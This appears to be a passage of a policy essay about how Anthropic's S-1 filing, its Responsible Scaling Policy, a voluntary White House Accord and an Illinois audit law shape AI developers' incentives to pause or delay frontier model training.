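In October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. thezvi considers the filing informative about who controls Anthropic and how the company's message to investors differs from what it says elsewhere. The filing matters for future pauses because new shareholders will bear part of the cost of a pause. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that Anthropic set up. The board can therefore strengthen the commitments to delay or weaken them further, and after a sale of shares it will have more investors to answer to.

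US securities law exposes a public company to lawsuits if it misleads investors about important risks, so a company that might stop training for months has good reason to tell them. Telling them could make a pause easier, since shareholders would have been warned, but the need to disclose firm commitments could equally encourage the company to avoid making them.

The voluntary White House Accord fails to slow the race in Gan's model because it does not reduce what a developer loses by pausing. Its provision for outside audits could still matter, because reliable audits could supply evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI both need under their own policies. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, and OpenAI's clause requires it to confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A rival's good audit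 could therefore oblige Anthropic to delay a model that it could otherwise release on the grounds that it lacked such evidence.

Illinois's audit law goes further than the accord by requiring the developers it covers to undergo an outside check. Complying is no longer voluntary adoption, but the law may affect what companies do voluntarily beyond it. A company has more reason to keep the promises in its safety policy if an auditor could find that it broke them. But an auditor who compares a company's conduct only with its own policy cannot object if the company has already withdrawn a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Such audits would even give companies a reason to promise less, unless the law or the auditor also sets minimum requirements for the policy.
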